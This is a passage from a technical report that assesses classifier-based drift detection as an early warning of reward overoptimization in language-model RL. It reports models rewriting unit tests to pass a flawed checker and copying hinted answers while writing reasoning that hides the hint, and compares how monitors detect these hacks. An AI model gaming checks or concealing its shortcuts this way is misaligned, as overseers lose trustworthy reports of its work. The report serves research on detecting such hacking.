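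$$\frac12-\frac14\sum_z\frac{(\rho(z)-\pi(z))^2}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}$$

In the three-response example at the start of the report, this would be 0.40 out of a possible 0.50.

The bug-fixing task used 22,000 faulty Python programs with unit tests and human corrections. The feature map removed the model's reasoning and kept the corrected program. VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent while making small edits like those of human programmers. Plain RLVR was about as accurate but tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite being prompted not to. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small without improving accuracy, so the discriminator had learned how people edit without learning which edits work.

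For story writing, the demonstrations were highly rated stories from Reddit. During training, a small Gemini model judged whether each new story was better than a human one, and GPT-5.5 did the final evaluation. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 percent. Plain RLVR did slightly better, but its stories differed more from the human ones on the 15 labeled features than those of any other method. More than half of RLVR's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of human ones, and 30 percent were overwritten, compared with almost none for the other methods.

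Whether the drift counts as overoptimization depends on the gold reward. RLVR drifted the furthest but also scored the highest on GPT-5.5's preference, so a drift alarm would have been false if that preference is the gold reward. The alarm would have been right if readers also want variety. GPT-5.5 compared one pair of stories at a time, and such comparisons can't show that half of a model's stories have the same mood.

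Training a model on human text doesn't guarantee that its output will resemble that text. SFT on the human stories lowered the win rate and increased the distance from human writing. The SFT model's stories fell into repetitive loops, probably because small errors accumulated as it wrote.

The feature map mattered a lot for stories. Damani and colleagues had a language model summarize each story's plot, style and tone, and gave the discriminator only the summary. When they gave the discriminator the full text instead, it relied heavily on length. The policy's response length then swung widely during training, and its stories won less often.

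### The flawed checker

The third task gave the clearest result. The model received an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that tests its answer in another, and had to return both. It could pass by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test. The proxy reward ran the returned test, while the gold reward ran the original. Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on demonstrations, then applied either plain RLVR with one of three KL coefficients or VARL:

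| Method | KL coefficient β | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0, 0.001 and 0.01 | Above 96% in every case |
| VARL | 0.001 | 1% |

Under VARL, hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues think that once rewritten tests became common, the discriminator learned to recognize them as the policy's output, and the reward for them collapsed. Multiplying the two rewards mattered because when they added the rewards instead, a recognized hack could still earn credit for passing.

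The KL comparison is weaker evidence against the KL penalty than it looks, because the coefficients were so small. One in ten of the demonstrations contained a hack. If the starting model hacked at the same rate, a policy that always hacks would have a KL of log 10, or 2.3 nats. At β = 0.01, the penalty would subtract only 0.023 points, while a pass earns 1. For the penalty to cancel the reward for a pass, β would have to be about 0.43. But at that β, a policy that went from solving 20 percent of puzzles honestly to solving all of them honestly would also lose 0.70 points. A stronger penalty might therefore have reduced hacking, but it would probably have slowed honest progress too.

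The small coefficients and the starting model's own hacks seem a better explanation for the failure than the one Damani and colleagues give. They argue that a KL penalty works token by token, while hacking is a property of the whole response. But the token penalties, added up and averaged over responses, equal the KL between the two distributions of whole responses.

The demonstrations in this task came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, so the discriminator measured distance from another model, not from people. The demonstrations had a 10 percent hacking rate, which makes the policy's measured rate of 1 percent harder to explain. If the discriminator detected only whether the test file had changed, it would stop penalizing changes once the policy made them as rarely as the demonstrations did, and at least 10 percent of the passing responses would still be hacks. Perhaps the policy's rewritten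 tests looked different from o4-mini's.

VARL shows that pressure from a discriminator can keep a policy from hacking, but not that a rise in the discriminator's accuracy would have been an early sign of hacking. That accuracy can't be used to gauge drift, because the discriminator trained only on policy responses that passed the check, half of them from a store going back to the start of training, and it stopped updating whenever its accuracy on the latest batch was 80 percent or more.

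### False alarms

Genuine improvement also makes a policy's text differ from human text, so a classifier can detect optimization that has succeeded. A run in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) shows how this could cause a false alarm. A small Qwen model was trained against a judge that estimated the probability that each answer was correct. An answer key, which the judge never had, showed whether each of the 25,600 answers in a run was correct. The judge's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 0.074 on average, about half the error of a standard judge. The gap between reward and true accuracy stayed flat throughout training, and the average reward never exceeded the true accuracy. Responses grew longer, although the extra length did not increase the reward. A classifier retrained at each checkpoint would probably have detected the growing length, and a tester could have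 stopped a run that had no overoptimization.

Reward models can also work well far from their training data. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human ratings in one language and used them to optimize text in another. A classifier could easily tell English summaries from Spanish ones, yet human judges preferred the optimized text to the unoptimized text in up to about 70 percent of cases. The KL from the SFT model did not fully explain which language pairs worked well. Sometimes a reward model trained on another language gave better results than one trained on the same language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a policy writing in Spanish has little opportunity to exploit an English reward model's bias toward particular English words.

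A reasonable reply to the language example is that the difference between English and Spanish existed before training, whereas optimization searches specifically for responses that the reward model overrates. Differences that appear during training are therefore more suspicious than those present from the start, and the change in discriminability should be more informative than its level. This reply doesn't apply to the longer answers in the calibrated run, because they appeared during training.

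A better choice of features might. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict human preferences. They then measured how far each response lay from the SFT model's responses in the reward model's internal representation, using the Mahalanobis distance

$$d^2=(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

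where h is the response's representation and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance for SFT responses. If those representations are normally distributed, d² has a known distribution, so each response gets a p-value. The share of responses with p below 0.01 is their gauge of reward hacking, and they propose it for deciding when to stop training. An unchanged policy would score about 1 percent.

Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues found that hacked responses were outliers, while normal RLHF responses stayed close to the SFT model's. If that holds generally, distance in the right representation can separate exploitation from improvement, which distance between raw texts can't do. One weakness in the evidence is that GPT-4 labeled the hacked responses and may have caught only the obviously strange ones, which any measure of strangeness would also flag. The method also compares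 the policy with the SFT model, so it doesn't measure distance from human text.

### Misses

Harmful behavior in 2 percent of outputs barely changes the classifier's accuracy, as the sample-size calculation showed. An exploit that earns a high reward usually becomes more common than that. In a mathematics experiment in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), hacking had spread to more than 90 percent of responses by about step 20. Behavior that the reward doesn't favor isn't reinforced in this way, so a harmful side effect could stay at 2 percent for a whole run while barely changing the measured drift.

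Exploits can also look like ordinary human writing. In the same experiment, the prompts contained a hint, which was the correct answer disguised as a problem number. The model learned to copy the answer while writing a plausible solution that never mentioned the hint. To identify the hacks, Wang and colleagues replaced the hint with a wrong answer. If the model was right with the true hint but wrong with the false one, it had been copying.

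Monitors that relied on the text did badly. The table gives F1 scores, which are high only if a method finds most of the hacks and raises few false alarms:

| Method | Mathematics, early training | Code | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the reasoning | At most 43% | About 10% | About 40% |
| Reasoning cut short to see when the answer is fixed | At most 53% | About 60% | About 60% |
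| Gradient fingerprints | Higher than both | About 80% | About 80% |

A gradient fingerprint is a compressed record of how the model's weights would have to change to make a response more likely. Wang and colleagues sorted the fingerprints into two clusters, then had a strong language model read 16 responses from each to identify which cluster contained the hacks. The other methods had no such help, so the comparison somewhat favors the fingerprints. Nobody tried a classifier trained against human solutions, but it would have had little to detect, because a copied answer with a sensible derivation looks much like a solution a person might write.

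Sycophancy poses the same difficulty, because a policy that agrees with a user's mistaken claim uses normal language, and people do it too. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* that even a group of reward models can miss exploits like this, because they all learned the same biases from the same data.

Errors on familiar text are common, too. In Dai and colleagues' data, the proxy disagreed with the gold model on 24 percent of supported pairs and 42 percent of unsupported ones. At those rates, most disagreements concern supported text unless unsupported responses make up more than about 37 percent of the total. Many of these errors are probably noise that cancels out over a training run, but a consistent bias doesn't cancel, and the policy can exploit it without writing anything unusual.

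The best response to such cases is to give the classifier the information that would reveal the exploit. The discriminator in the puzzle task could catch rewritten tests because its input included the test file. It would have missed them if the feature map had passed on only the proposed solution. For sycophancy, the input would have to include the user's claim and the correct answer. This approach works only for exploits that someone has already thought of, which seriously limits its use as a general alarm.

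### When the policy trains against the classifier

Even a very accurate classifier can fail once it becomes part of the reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to predict whether a mathematical solution would turn out to be correct. It separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.96. But among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, it tended to give longer ones lower scores (correlation −0.43). When Li and colleagues froze the network and used its raw score as the only reward, the policy stopped reasoning. After they partly corrected the length bias, the policy did better for a while than one trained on true correctness, then lost its gains.

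Correcting for length and reducing the score to pass or fail finally worked. A policy gets no extra reward for raising a score that already passes, so exploiting the remaining bias would increase its reward much less. The result matched training on true labels. Developers who want a discriminator in the reward could try the same thing, though the signal would be coarser.

The separate classifier that measures drift should preferably differ from the reward classifier in architecture and features, and it should not be used to choose between runs. A developer who runs 20 similar training runs and releases the one with the lowest discriminability has done best-of-20 sampling against the classifier, so that run's score will understate its drift. A fresh classifier and fresh samples would give a fairer estimate, but would still miss any drift that neither classifier can detect.

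### The experiment that would validate the warning

To test whether discriminability is a useful warning of overoptimization, researchers could track discriminability, KL, proxy reward and gold reward at every checkpoint of many training runs. They could then check which measure best predicts when the gold reward peaks. No published study appears to have done this with a classifier trained against human text.

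The runs should vary in how prone they are to overoptimization. Ackermann and colleagues tried KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.05, which is a sensible range, and several reward models of different quality would add variety. Some runs should train directly on the gold reward. The policy then changes a great deal without exploiting a flawed proxy, so these runs show how often drift raises a false alarm.

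The gold reward is the hardest part to get. Tasks with computable answers provide an exact one, but few of them come with a large corpus of human responses. Stories have a large human corpus but no exact reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trains a story-writing model against a reward model built from human preferences, and scores its checkpoints on a separate creative-writing benchmark. In a test of their own method, Dai and colleagues had GPT-4o compare responses from different checkpoints and converted the win rates into Elo scores. On the usual scale, a checkpoint with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of comparisons. Either approach gives every checkpoint a score, but people should also rate a subset of the responses, in case the judge has the same biases as the proxy.

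At each checkpoint, the tester would record the following on the same prompts:

- proxy reward and gold reward
- KL from the original model, for whole responses
- average response length
- accuracy of a retrained classifier against the human corpus, with and without length control
- accuracy of another classifier against the reward model's training responses.

Simple correlations would be misleading because most of these quantities rise during training, so each would correlate with the others and with the step number. A better test treats each measure as a rule for stopping training. The tester picks the threshold that would have worked best on half of the runs, then stops each of the remaining runs when the measure first crosses that threshold. The gold reward lost is the peak gold reward minus the gold reward at the stopping point. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the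 true peak, so the tester should use one set of prompts to locate the peak and another to compute the scores.

In Yang and colleagues' runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 was 3.0 points below its peak on medical questions and 17.1 points below on science questions. These gaps suggest roughly how much loss a good stopping rule could prevent. A fixed step limit might avoid much of that loss, so discriminability has to beat a fixed limit as well as KL and length. It should also beat spending the same money on human ratings of a few hundred outputs.

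The number of runs determines the experiment's power, because checkpoints from one run are not independent. Suppose the costs of two stopping rules differ by 2 points on average, and the difference varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. Detecting it with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level takes

$$(1.645+0.842)^2\times\left(\tfrac{4}{2}\right)^2\approx 25$$

test runs, and about as many again for choosing the thresholds. That is affordable with small models. The answer might not carry over to large ones, or to tasks with other kinds of exploit.

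I would count the idea as supported if discriminability rose before the peak in runs with flawed rewards, rose much less in runs trained on the gold reward, and still improved the stopping rule after controlling for KL, length and step number.

### What to check next

Without such evidence, a change in discriminability justifies looking more closely at a run but not stopping it. The most useful next step depends on the other measurements.

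| Reading | Possible explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminability and proxy reward rise, but discriminability stays flat with lengths matched | The policy has learned to write more or less | Have people compare long and short answers that have similar proxy scores |
| Both rise, even with lengths matched | Improvement, exploitation or a mixture | Measure the gold reward on fresh samples from this checkpoint and an earlier one |
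| Discriminability rises while the proxy is flat or falling | Unstable training or degenerate text | Read the texts that the classifier identifies most confidently |
| Discriminability is flat while the proxy rises quickly | Better content, or an exploit in ordinary prose | Remove the suspected shortcut, such as a hint or an editable test, and score the policy again |
| Discriminability is near its maximum from step 0 | Saturation | Use shorter excerpts or fewer features, and compare with step-0 samples |
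| Discriminability falls while the proxy rises | The policy is becoming more like people, or is exploiting a classifier in the reward | Train a new classifier that has had no influence on the run |
| Average accuracy is flat, but a few texts have extreme scores | A rare new behavior | Count the behavior in fresh samples from the policy and from people |
| Discriminability rises just as much in a run trained on the gold reward | The classifier is responding to improvement | Change the feature map before using it as a warning |
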